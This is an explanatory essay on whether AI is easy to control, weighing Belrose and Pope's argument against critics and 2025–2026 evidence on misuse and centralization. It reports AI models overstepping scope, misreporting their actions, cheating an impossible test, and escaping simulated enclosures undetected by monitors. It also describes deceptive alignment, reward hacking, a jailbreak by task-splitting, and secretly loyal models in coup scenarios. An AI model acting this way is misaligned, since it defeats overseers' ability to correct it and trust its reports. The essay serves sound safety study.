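# If AI Is Easy to Control, Are Misuse and Centralization the Main Risks? The Argument of Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope

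## What did Belrose and Pope claim?

In 2023 two machine-learning researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argued that artificial intelligence is easy to control and that the chance of human extinction through AI is about 1%. Much of the earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk assumed instead that nobody knows how to give a very capable AI the aims its makers want it to have, so such an AI could end up taking power from them. If Belrose and Pope are right, there is less reason to worry about that and more reason to worry about people misusing AI, which is an older concern. An AI that reliably follows orders will also follow them for criminals and for officials who want to hold on to power.

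People on both sides of this dispute often conflate control with alignment. Belrose and Pope use a broad sense of control, in which an AI is controllable if its operators can reliably get it to do what they want, whether by training it, instructing it or altering its internals. Alignment means giving an AI values or aims that fit those of its operators or of people generally. Those aims can differ greatly, since an AI could fit its operators' aims perfectly and be a disaster for everyone else. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) leans toward defining alignment by the operator's aims, borrowing alignment researcher Paul Christiano's picture of an assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the operator wants.

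Misalignment risk is the risk that an AI pursuing aims nobody intended will cause a catastrophe, at worst by taking power from humans. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI that does what they ask. Centralization is the concentration of AI capability, and the power it brings, in a few companies, governments or individuals. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) are public. People often call such models "open source", a looser term. An AI pause is a government-enforced halt to training systems more capable than existing ones, which in September 2023 meant systems more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4.

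### The authors and the texts

Belrose was head of interpretability at EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases its language models openly. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Nora Belrose* covers her work on "concept erasure", a way of removing a chosen concept from a network's internal representations.

Pope was a doctoral student in computer science. According to Oregon State University's February 2024 profile of him, *The conscience of AI*, he moved from physics into AI around 2019 because he feared that the default path would end badly. His early research at the university looked at how small a change to a movie review would make a language model switch its verdict from positive to negative. This work made him less worried about AI. In September 2023 he won a $50,000 first prize from the foundation Open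 Philanthropy for an essay against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly outpace its good behavior, as human abilities supposedly outpaced the "goals" of evolution.

Belrose and Pope published the argument in pieces over about three months. On September 16, 2023, Belrose posted the case against a pause on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as part of a debate week. Belrose refers readers to Pope's entry in the same debate, *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, which is less about the pause than about how controllable AI could shift power toward those who already have it.

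Pope next made the argument in a live debate with the tech entrepreneur Liron Shapira in October 2023, which Shapira published as a transcript in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Pope said that alignment had been "basically solved" for a couple of years. He credited training on human demonstrations and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers.

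Pope used "solved" to mean that the discipline could keep pace with AI, which is a narrower claim than it sounds. He compared this to car suspensions. A suspension from a 1960s car would do badly in a modern high-performance car, but engineers know how to build suspensions and can keep up as cars get faster. He expected current techniques to work well enough on the most likely superintelligent systems to avoid exterminating the human race, but not perfectly. He also granted that some of the unknowns about how machine learning works could turn out to make alignment very hard.

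Belrose and Pope published their joint essay, *AI is easy to control*, in late 2023 on a new website promoting AI optimism. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) had responded by December 1 with *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Neither Belrose nor Pope based their optimism on AI staying weak. In the debate with Shapira, Pope imagined systems within five years that would program as well as the best human in every language at once, but faster and more cheaply. A February 2024 NonZero Newsletter interview with Belrose includes a segment on the prospect of AI taking her job within two years.

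### What the 1% covers

As Byrnes quotes it, the essay put the risk that future AI drives humanity extinct at 1%. Belrose and Pope thought a risk of that size deserved attention, but called it "not the dominant source of risk in the world". Each also gave a similar figure separately. In the September debate, Belrose put existential risk from technical alignment failure "in the 1-2% range", in a comment that doesn't explain the estimate. In February 2024, Pope told Oregon State University that "pure AI doom" had a probability below 1%.

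In the phrase about dominance, Belrose and Pope rank AI extinction below some other danger in the world, but they don't say whether that danger is misuse of AI, centralization or something else. A low estimate for one danger cannot by itself show that another is large.

Byrnes argued that even if there were an easy technical solution to control, somebody would fail to use it. A person determined to win a war or make a fortune might build an AI that pursues the same goal with equal determination, and that AI, if capable enough, might escape human control. Byrnes thought a catastrophic takeover was likely even if control were technically easy, and could not see how anyone who considered the matter fairly would put the probability as low as 1%.

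Belrose answered in the comments under the reply that the 1% excludes "misuse-flavored failure modes". In the same thread, Byrnes called the case of the careless builder a catastrophic accident, not misuse. The case doesn't fit neatly into either category as defined above, because the builder chose the AI's goal but never intended the AI to escape or take over. If such cases count as misuse, the estimate for rogue AI can stay near 1% while the chance of an AI taking over is considerably higher. Belrose and Byrnes therefore disagree partly about what to count, though plainly not only about that.

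### The argument in three steps

Put together, the texts yield an argument that a reader can test one step at a time:

1. AI is easy to control, so misalignment risk is small.
2. What remains is danger from the humans in control, through misuse and centralization.
3. Policy should therefore spread access to AI and avoid measures that concentrate power.

Belrose and Pope both hold the first step of the argument, that AI is easy to control, and their joint essay is its main statement. Belrose argues this from the fact that developers can read and change every parameter of a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Pope argues that people have much stronger means of controlling AIs than of controlling one another. In the essay, they extend the claim to superhuman AI because they expect each generation of controllable systems to help control the next.

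This is mostly a comparative claim (AI will be easier to control than people are), and getting from there to 1% takes a further argument. People are not very controllable, and humanity has the safety record it does partly because no single person is strong enough to overpower the rest.

The low estimate of misalignment risk depends on a forecast of gradual progress as well as on the view that AI is easy to control. Belrose attributes almost all of the catastrophic misalignment risk to "fast takeoff", in which one or a few AIs become far more capable so suddenly that nobody has time to notice and correct mistakes. Someone who expects such a jump could accept everything Belrose and Pope say about training neural networks and still arrive at a higher estimate.

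The second step is mainly Pope's. He told Oregon State University that he worried less about a malicious "ghost in the machine" than about what people will do with the technology, who will have access to it and who will benefit. His examples were more effective censorship and a "values lock-in", in which social progress stops. He also thought the public should worry more about over-centralization.

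This step has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, whatever dangers people pose with AI remain even if misalignment is taken away. Pope holds the strong version. He thinks the easy control described in step 1 makes centralization worse, because it lets the rich and powerful buy loyal intelligence directly.

Belrose's fears about power focus on governments, especially the global authority that would have to enforce a worldwide pause. Those fears are in some tension with another part of her defense of the low estimate. In the thread under Byrnes's reply, she wrote that good AIs should be able to keep rogue ones in check, much as good people have more or less contained bad ones for millennia. She weakly expected defenders to have the advantage over attackers, mainly because of the centralization of power. If she is right, some of the safety in step 1 comes from the centralization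 that step 2 warns about, and a policy that spread power widely might slightly reduce that safety.

Belrose and Pope differ on the third step, at least in emphasis. Belrose is the one who firmly opposes a pause. She calls her opposition disjunctive, because she thinks a global pause that achieves its purpose is unlikely to happen and would be bad if it did, given the risk of permanent tyranny. In a comment, she put the chance of tyranny at a "ballpark" 30–40% if efforts to bring about such a pause worked. Her conclusion depends heavily on the estimate in step 1 that misalignment risk is only 1–2%. Someone who put that risk at 50% could accept her figure for tyranny, consider the two outcomes equally bad, and still favor a pause, provided it removed most of the misalignment risk.

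Belrose's post relies less on step 2 than one might expect. Its three main reasons against a pause are that it would hold back alignment research, make a fast takeoff more likely, and push development underground or to laxer countries. All three concern whether AI will be built safely, so they would give some reason to oppose a pause even to a reader who doesn't particularly fear centralization. Belrose covers the tyranny argument in a short passage and in a clarification she added at the top after commenters misread her.

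Pope also wants wide access to AI. In his entry in the debate, he proposes rules to prevent lasting, extreme gaps between the AI available to the public and the AI available to the wealthy, political elites and security services. He does not oppose regulation or pauses as such, and he does not treat regulation as inherently centralizing. He thinks a pause that affected all the leading laboratories equally would very likely reduce centralization, since others could catch up, while one that affected only half of them would probably increase it. He grants that AI regulation might reduce centralization on average.

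Open-weight models are the least developed part of step 3 in these texts. Belrose argues against a pause in her September post without discussing them. They come up in the extra portion of the NonZero Newsletter interview, which has one segment on whether to open-source AI and another on "two roads to AI authoritarianism".

### Reception and later statements

The first objections were to the policy conclusion. David Manheim, who also took part in the debate week, complained in a comment on Belrose's post that she was attacking a straw man, a temporary pause in some countries. He had proposed national measures as a step toward international regulation. Belrose replied that calling a measure a stop-gap does not bring about the international agreement.

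People who disagreed with the joint essay took it seriously and were fairly friendly in their responses. Byrnes welcomed it as substantive and found many of its optimistic points plausible for AI trained much as language models were in 2023. But he expected the most powerful future systems to learn quite differently, and he asked Belrose and Pope to say explicitly that the essay would not apply to those systems. Belrose refused, arguing that the essay's arguments hold for nearly any AI whose developers can optimize its internals directly.

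Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who commented under Byrnes's post, agreed that developers have several advantages with neural networks that nobody has with humans. But he did not think a figure below 1% was justified without a concrete proposal for carrying alignment from each generation of AI to a smarter one. Shapira, whose own estimate was about 50% by 2040, called 1% crazy. He got Pope to agree that Pope was more optimistic than OpenAI, which then had a project to find something better than RLHF for superintelligent systems.

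Others had already reached similar policy conclusions with different arguments. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power, and that openness was better. His argument relies much less on step 1, since a person can fear concentrated power without a firm view on how hard AI is to control.

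Belrose and Pope both stood by the thesis through 2024. Pope did so in the Oregon State profile. In a later exchange over whether AIs will scheme against their makers, Belrose wrote that future AIs would be "much more aligned than humans", because people will have so much more control over them. In an interview that Machine Learning Street Talk released in November 2024, she again disputed the scenario in which a powerful AI pursues dangerous goals of its own. Shapira has since republished the debate with Pope, now introduced as Dr. Pope, but the recording is from 2023. Pope's verdict in October 2023 was "basically solved", with GPT-4 as the leading example.

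## Is AI easy to control?

In their joint essay, Belrose and Pope predict that AI, "even superhuman AI, will remain much more controllable than humans". AI developers can do the equivalent of editing an employee's brain, or of rehearsing a conversation a thousand times with someone who forgets each attempt, and an employer can do neither. Even if AI comes to think too fast for people to supervise, Belrose and Pope expect that giving it human values will be easy.

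### Access to the network

Belrose calls neural networks "white boxes" because developers have full read and write access to them, at almost no cost. Brain scanners pick up only coarse traces of activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Parents therefore have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents want just to rebel. Belrose finds it striking that such crude methods produce mostly decent adults, and she expects developers with direct access to do much better.

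Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the more pessimistic AI safety groups, replied that having access to a network's parameters is far from understanding them. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) called this access a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of interpretability research undermined that hope. He also thought that as people learned how networks work, they would probably find out how to make them far more capable before they found out how to align them.

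Pope replied under the post that Soares had misread the claim, which is about optimization and has almost nothing to do with interpretability. According to Pope, a training method that uses a network's internals controls the network better than one that doesn't, even if the person running it has no idea how the network works.

That answers Soares's objection as he put it, but developers who don't understand a network can correct only the faults that show up in something they measure. Byrnes wanted both sides to drop the terms "white box" and "black box" and agree that developers have this access to a language model but might still need decades to explain why it wrote "apple" and not "banana". He thought neither fact was enough on its own to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

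### Gradient descent and hidden plans

Gradient descent is the standard way of using this access. Developers choose a measure of error, the loss *L*, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes how *L* would change with each parameter. The training program then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the parameters together, ∇L(θ) is the gradient and η is the step size. The program repeats this step until performance stops improving.

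Belrose argues that this procedure is almost impossible to trick, because it takes into account everything the network computes on the way to its answer. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its user, gradient descent would "almost surely make it less likely to do that in the future". She reasons that gradient descent tends to favor the simplest solution that performs well, and plotting a murder doesn't improve people's ratings of the AI's answers. In the joint essay, she and Pope add that training can dismantle the circuitry behind the plot and reuse it for something that does improve performance.

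Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* supports part of this. Gradient hacking is when an AI deliberately influences its own training to keep aims that training would otherwise remove. Gradient descent adjusts each part of the network in proportion to its effect on the loss, so it gradually removes a circuit that causes bad behavior. Sam Marks, who disagreed with much of the essay, accepted that gradient-based training makes this kind of resistance harder.

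An AI may not need to resist, though. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, imagines that training happens to produce an AI that wants something unrelated to humanity, understands that it must score well to get it, and so scores well. In the formula, the AI's aims affect the update only through the loss. If a helpful network and one that is only pretending to be helpful give the same answers throughout training, their losses are equal, so the loss doesn't favor either one. The pretender's aim also motivates its good answers, so removing that aim alone could make its score worse. Conjecture's argument doesn't cover this case, because it is about circuits that cause bad behavior during training, and Samin's AI behaves well until training is over.

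Belrose and Pope's answer has to rest on simplicity. Pope thinks networks are biased toward the shortest chain of computation that solves a problem, because short chains constrain fewer parameters and so there are more ways to build them. Training would then be more likely to produce an AI that simply helps than one that helps because it has worked out that helping serves a secret aim. This may well be true, but it is an empirical claim about how networks learn, and the argument about secret plots depends on it. Marks did not trust anyone's understanding of these biases enough to treat them as strong evidence against a model behaving well in training and then pursuing other goals.

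Marks worried mainly about the score, because people reward answers that look good to them, which are not always the answers they would want if they knew everything. A capable AI could learn to slip in errors that its raters miss, or to tamper with the sensors they rely on. A bias toward simplicity does not help if pursuing the wrong aim earns a higher score. Developers could stop training before the AI learns to deceive, but then they would need a reason to think its good behavior was already robust.

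Marks gave the example of raters who press a thumbs-up button exactly when they are happy. An AI that cares about their happiness and one that cares about the button would then score the same in training. Marks thought both aims would be about equally simple for an AI that knew enough about the world. His objection is harder for Belrose and Pope to answer than Samin's, because a more powerful optimizer exploits a flawed score more thoroughly.

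### Inputs and experiments

Belrose and Pope also point out that developers fully control an AI's "sensory environment", meaning the text, images and other data it receives. Developers can test a change in many simulated settings and reset the AI's memory each time, which psychologists cannot do with people. The experiments are cheap and exactly repeatable, and the AI cannot adapt to the experimenter.

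The critics doubted that results from the laboratory would hold outside it. Soares expected a capable AI to find many ways of telling a real opportunity from a staged one. Samin similarly argued that nobody could trick such an AI into believing that a simulation was its first real chance to seize power. Soares also thought that humanity's first theory of how AI minds work would probably fail in new conditions, as Newton's mechanics failed at high energies despite all the evidence for it. People who had lost control to an AI could not go back and revise their theory as physicists did.

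These objections matter mainly for an AI that has a reason to hide something, because tests are then least informative about the behavior that developers most need to know about.

### Simple values, learned early

According to the essay, human values cannot be very complex, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. An AI should therefore learn them early, and an AI that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it grows more powerful.

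Soares thought this argument made the common mistake of confusing knowing what people want with caring about it. Nobody disputed that AI would know what people want. Pope answered that he and Belrose meant that a network can easily connect human values to its decisions, and that as its capacity to learn grows, it should become aligned before it can destroy civilization.

This requires early values to last, and Samin doubted that they would. As training makes a network more capable, it may replace a loose collection of habits with a more general way of pursuing goals. The network can then score well with many different goals, and gradient descent does not particularly favor keeping the old ones.

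Belrose also compares AI training to the brain's reward system, which is simple enough for the genome to encode yet reliably produces empathy, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. In AI training, people take the place of that system and provide far more detailed signals. Byrnes replied that human ratings capture the preferences of adults, which are quite different from the innate drives that helped form them, and that nobody yet knows what those drives are. Marks also doubted the comparison, since people may learn to care about one another partly because they have to cooperate with others of similar ability. AIs that live mostly among AIs might, by the same process, learn to care about AIs.

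### From one generation to the next

The reasons given so far apply most clearly to AI at around human level. Marks was "very optimistic" about AI at that level but complained that the essay did not make clear whether it covered anything smarter. Greenblatt pointed to the passage about each generation of AI helping to control the next, a process that Belrose and Pope think "can continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability".

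Greenblatt thought this worked only if each generation can make sure the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense. Developers might achieve something weaker, with enough monitoring and auditing to get useful work out of an AI they can't trust. To show why that is not enough, he supposed that every AI smarter than humans only pretends to be aligned, and turns on people once its tasks become too hard for them to check. Safeguards could hold for a while, but no generation could be trusted to supervise the next.

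Greenblatt had some hope for the general approach. Even AIs of roughly human ability could greatly speed up safety research, because they are fast and cheap to copy. But other AIs would speed up capabilities research too, and the safety work might take the equivalent of 300 top researchers working for 500 years. He was "somewhat optimistic" if developers could get a delay of one to three years at a critical point. He still put the risk of catastrophe from human-level systems at around 15% on the default path, because companies would run so many of them at such speed. Samin was less hopeful, because he thought any system able to do the work of aligning superhuman AI would itself be superhuman, so people would have to align it first.

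Belrose traces almost all the catastrophic risk to a fast takeoff, which would break the chain of supervision. If progress is gradual, well-tested AIs help align a successor that is only modestly stronger. After a large jump, the new AI may be smarter than its makers and all their trusted AIs combined. She thinks suddenness is a matter of degree, and that even "kinda discontinuous" progress is significantly riskier than smooth progress.

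Belrose expects smooth progress by default because capability follows a power law in computing power, with sharply diminishing returns. For example, if a model's error fell in proportion to C^−0.1, where C is the computing power used in training, halving the error would take 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much computing power. She also cites a re-analysis which found that abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly grew gradually under better measures.

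However, an AI's behavior may change suddenly even if its abilities grow gradually. Marks noted that training rewards an AI for tricking its overseers only once it can do so well, and that an AI cannot value the thumbs-up button before it knows the button exists. Either problem could therefore appear in a model only slightly more capable than the last.

### Other kinds of AI

Byrnes thought the essay did not cover "brain-like" AI, which would keep changing its own parameters as it thought. Even reading the morning newspaper would make such a system slightly different from the one its developers had tested. It could also reach an important insight without any input, as a person can while staring into space, so controlling its inputs would be less effective. And people can harbor a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it.

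Belrose replied that developers could let the AI learn in different environments as part of the experiment and see what happened. Continual learning is less stable, but the instability hurts capability as well as alignment. Byrnes would have to show that it hurts alignment much more, and in ways that testing would miss. Developers could also cut the AI's reasoning short, return it to an earlier state or "force it to explain itself in human language". She saw no reason to expect the human reward system to erase all secret desires.

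Belrose is right that most of the tools would still work if AI systems were designed differently. Byrnes made the narrower point that the evidence might not carry over, because we can infer little from good behavior in language models about a system that learns by other means. His case is still hypothetical, since the most thoroughly studied systems of 2026 are language models.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

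In September 2023 Pope observed that each OpenAI assistant had been more robustly aligned than the last, and he saw no strong reason to expect a sudden reversal. A reversal came three years later with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, explained that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

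These are ordinary failures, and neither implies that the model wanted power. OpenAI caught both before release, as Belrose's account of testing and correction would predict. But a developer that hands oversight to AIs needs them to report honestly, so the second failure matters for the plan to have each generation of AI supervise the next.

Testing did not catch everything. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them real access. Developers can in principle control all of an AI's inputs, but in these cases they did not know what the inputs were.

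Anthropic found that the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued their task recklessly even when this could do harm. Audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. The gap Soares described between access and understanding evidently remained. Investigators had access to the parameters and the training data but found no single root cause, and their analysis of one model's internals only "weakly suggested" that its statements might differ from what was going on inside it.

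The same assessment also contains considerable support for Belrose and Pope. The models never departed from their assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no concealment, coordination or goals beyond the task. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. Additional alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model responsible took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic was cautious about this improvement because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. Soares had raised this difficulty with staged tests.

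The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with a test that was accidentally impossible to solve. AISI reports that a model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Cases like this give some support to Marks's worry, because a model can pass an impossible test only by doing something the evaluator doesn't want. They are still a long way from takeover, because the model was trying to get a result that its testers had asked for.

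Other findings are more encouraging. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes how the time experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The experts could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. These results concern resistance to users, which Belrose distinguishes from alignment. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) relays evidence more relevant to takeover. The AI Security Institute found that models could underperform on purpose when told to, but it had no evidence yet that they spontaneously tried to do so or to copy themselves.

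The evidence from December 2026 is worse for the generational argument. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved", and the institute considers monitoring AI agents more important for that reason. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

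The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that when researchers had models try to escape the least secure of several simulated enclosures, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting the monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so at most about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

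This is better evidence of ability than of motive, because the models were told to try to escape. Nobody has shown how often they would do it unprompted. The results do weaken one of Belrose's replies to Byrnes, that developers can make an AI explain its reasoning in words. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. They also need to write down less of their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) linked better unwritten reasoning to better base models. They expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide to how models reason as models grow more intelligent.

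Models may therefore be getting both safer and harder to monitor, a possibility that Mills (2026) raised in September in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. Belrose and Pope could accept both trends if training reliably produced good aims, since people have less need to watch an AI that they can trust. Greenblatt's weaker kind of control would still need monitoring, because it relies on catching an AI that may not be trustworthy. Belrose's argument also requires relevant abilities to grow in modest steps, and not all of them have. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about forty minutes, while the hardest problems that earlier tested models could solve would take about six.

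## If control is easy, are misuse and centralization the main dangers?

If Belrose and Pope are right that AI is easy to control, the dangers from people might rank first only because the danger from rogue AI has shrunk. Pope makes the stronger claim that easy control also makes centralization worse.

### Loyal intelligence for sale

Pope notes that rich and poor people have roughly similar minds, a condition he calls "universal basic intelligence". Wealthy people can hire clever employees, but they cannot buy minds far beyond everyone else's, and employees have rights and opinions and can quit. Anyone who wants to run a country therefore needs many people to cooperate. Pope expects this to change once governments, companies and rich individuals can "directly convert money into extremely loyal intelligence".

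If AIs are easy to control, they will be loyal to whoever controls them. Rich developers have an enormous advantage in building the most capable ones, because models improve as developers spend more on size, data and computing power. Pope gives the example of OpenAI, which stopped being a pure non-profit so that it could raise enough investment. He also expects AIs to be better than people at controlling other AIs, which he thinks will centralize power further.

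The result could be societies more centralized than any in history. Pope thinks that beyond some point such societies "probably don't recover", and that AI no more capable than GPT-4 might be enough to push them past it. He gives little argument for this, but Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar supplied much of one in a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. They observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler with AI soldiers and AI workers could ignore a general strike, and could eventually replace even loyal supporters.

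Pope's simplest example is surveillance. An authoritarian government could have AI read everyone's messages and decide whom to imprison. It could also use smartphones to monitor much of what people say aloud. In 2023, Pope thought the main obstacle was collecting this material, since existing models could already evaluate it.

In free countries, Pope worried most about manipulation tailored to one person. The attacker first builds a proxy, a model that imitates how the target learns and changes their mind. The attacker then searches for a series of inputs that shifts the proxy's beliefs in the desired direction, and arranges for the target to have the matching experiences. Pope doubted that any existing language model could serve as this proxy, but only because nobody had designed one to do so. He noted that the most effective attacks on ChatGPT also start with a proxy, using a much weaker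 model.

The surveillance example is much stronger than the manipulation example because it needs only an AI that sorts text as instructed. Manipulation needs a faithful copy of how a particular mind changes over time, and the fact that an attack on one language model also works on another is weak evidence that it would work on a person.

Pope accepts that some forces work against centralization, and he expects one of the main ones to be that running a trained model costs far less than training it. Once an AI has a skill, its owner can cheaply offer that skill to millions more people, so a powerful organization gains less from employing the few humans who have it. Unfortunately, low running costs would also make it affordable to read everyone's messages.

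### Whose control?

Users regularly get models to do things that developers trained them to refuse. Belrose and Pope do not think this is evidence against easy control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". Pope describes a contest in which developers train a model never to insult people, some users find prompts that make it do so, and the developers retrain it. The model typically follows whoever acted last. He thinks that concluding from this that AI is inherently hard to control would be like watching ping-pong and concluding that the balls naturally tend to reverse direction.

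Sam Marks found this hard to follow. In the comments under Byrnes's reply, he pointed out that the developer had wanted a model that would never produce racist text, whatever anyone typed, but a user could get it to do so with little effort. The developer had therefore failed at alignment, even though the attacker had succeeded. Marks attributed part of the failure to habits left over from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue web text of every kind, and removing those habits is part of aligning a model. Another commenter defended the essay by arguing that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so a human is still in control.

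Marks and Pope hardly disagree about what happens in a jailbreak. If "the operator" means the developer, Marks is right that the models of 2023 were not reliably controllable. If it means the user, Pope is right, but then anyone with access to a controllable AI can use it for their own purposes. On Pope's answer, jailbreaks are poor evidence of rogue AI but good evidence of the potential for misuse.

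In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that fits his description. Anthropic believed the attackers worked for the Chinese state. They used its Claude model against about thirty organizations and broke into a few. To get around the model's training, they split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, though it sometimes made up results. The harm fell far short of a catastrophe, but the case shows that organized groups misuse AI as well as lone criminals, and that a model can do serious damage while doing roughly what its user asks.

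### A larger share of a smaller total

None of this yet shows that misuse and centralization are large dangers, because their rank alone doesn't establish their size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% from misalignment, 2% from misuse and 4% from centralization, and that at most one of these catastrophes can happen, so the chances add up. Easy control then cuts the chance from misalignment to 1% and leaves the other two unchanged.

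| Danger | Chance before | Share of total | Chance after | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10% | 62.5% | 1% | 14.3% |
| Misuse | 2% | 12.5% | 2% | 28.6% |
| Centralization | 4% | 25% | 4% | 57.1% |
| Total | 16% | 100% | 7% | 100% |

Misuse and centralization now make up about 86% of the total risk, but they still come to 6 percentage points. Their share rose because the other risks shrank, so the world is much safer.

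The other risks would grow slightly, because a world that avoids a misalignment catastrophe can still go wrong in other ways. In the example, without assuming easy control, 90 of every 100 possible futures avoid a misalignment catastrophe, and 6 of those 90 go wrong in another way. If easy control prevents the catastrophe in 9 more futures, and those 9 have the same risk of going wrong in another way, the total risk from other causes rises from 6% to 6.6%.

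The ranking also depends on how bad each outcome is. Davidson argues that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so, but he also considers that it might be only a tenth as bad. In that case, the 4% chance of centralization is as bad as a 0.4% chance of an AI takeover, and misalignment would be the larger risk even at 1%. Pope's belief that overcentralized societies don't recover therefore matters a lot, because a permanent tyranny is far worse than one that lasts for decades.

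Real dangers may also come several at a time. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, went through the possible disasters and guessed that if AI turns out badly, the cause will probably be a "hot mess" of lesser troubles such as job losses, a terrorist attack, government panic and an arms race. That combination is hard to place in any one row of the table.

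### Does obedient AI raise the other risks?

In the example, easy control removes 9 points of risk, so misuse and centralization would have to become two and a half times as likely, rising from 6 points to 15, to cancel the benefit. Nobody can say with any confidence whether they would rise that much, but there are reasons to expect some increase.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They do not share Pope's optimism, because they think misaligned AI could also be catastrophic. But they think developers could, in principle, align AI without increasing the risk of misuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research could help censors, argues that alignment methods create this risk because they work for any purpose. A government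 could use the techniques that keep a model from spreading hate speech to keep it from discussing a massacre.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about several routes to a coup. A head of state could press for military AI that puts the leader's orders above the law. Leaders of an AI project could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons or plan the takeover. They might not need many weapons, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

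In the most striking scenario that Davidson and his co-authors describe, the head of an AI company has its AI workforce make the next generation of models secretly loyal to one person. That generation does the same to its successor, and so on until the armed forces are using these secretly loyal models. Belrose and Pope's hope for superhuman AI depends on a similar chain, in which each generation helps to control the next. If AIs can reliably pass on good behavior, they can presumably pass on a hidden allegiance too. In this scenario, AI being easy to control makes the danger from humans worse. Davidson and his co-authors think that countermeasures could reduce the risk substantially, and some of them, such as alignment audits, would also help against rogue AI.

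Developers could train AI to refuse to take part in a power grab, but such an AI would not be fully controllable in Belrose and Pope's sense, at least not by the person ordering the power grab. Barak worries about AI tax officials who would never leak or resign when told to go after the government's opponents, yet he thinks relying on an AI's good character to prevent such abuse is "doomed to fail". An AI inside a classified facility can't read the news or talk to a neighbor, so it may not know what it is part of. He also doesn't want AI to have the autonomy that such resistance would require.

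Barak would rather use controllable AI to watch the people in power. Operators can erase an AI monitor's memory, so they could show it secrets they would not show a human inspector, and officials could not hide wrongdoing from it in a mass of documents. This would use the advantages that Belrose and Pope describe to counter centralization. This oversight works only if the overseers also have strong models, and Barak notes that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive.

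He is more hopeful about some kinds of misuse. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because it makes bugs cheap to fix and could give even a small hospital a round-the-clock security team. He is less sure about biological weapons, because many potential attackers may already be able to get the materials and mainly lack the knowledge. The argument that obedient AI raises risk seems stronger for centralization than for misuse. Victims of misuse can often get obedient AI of their own, while a government that has taken control of the best systems can deny them to everyone else.

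### When people don't use the solution

Easy control reduces misalignment risk only if people use it, and Byrnes expects that some won't. Besides builders bent on winning a war or making a fortune, he expects some people to decide that it's unethical to create only subservient AIs with no aspirations of their own. Others will be sure that a catastrophe is impossible, or will trust a guardrail that doesn't work. A few would welcome AI as the next step in evolution even if humanity died out. And some will make dangerous AIs just to see what happens, as in 2023, when a user told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity.

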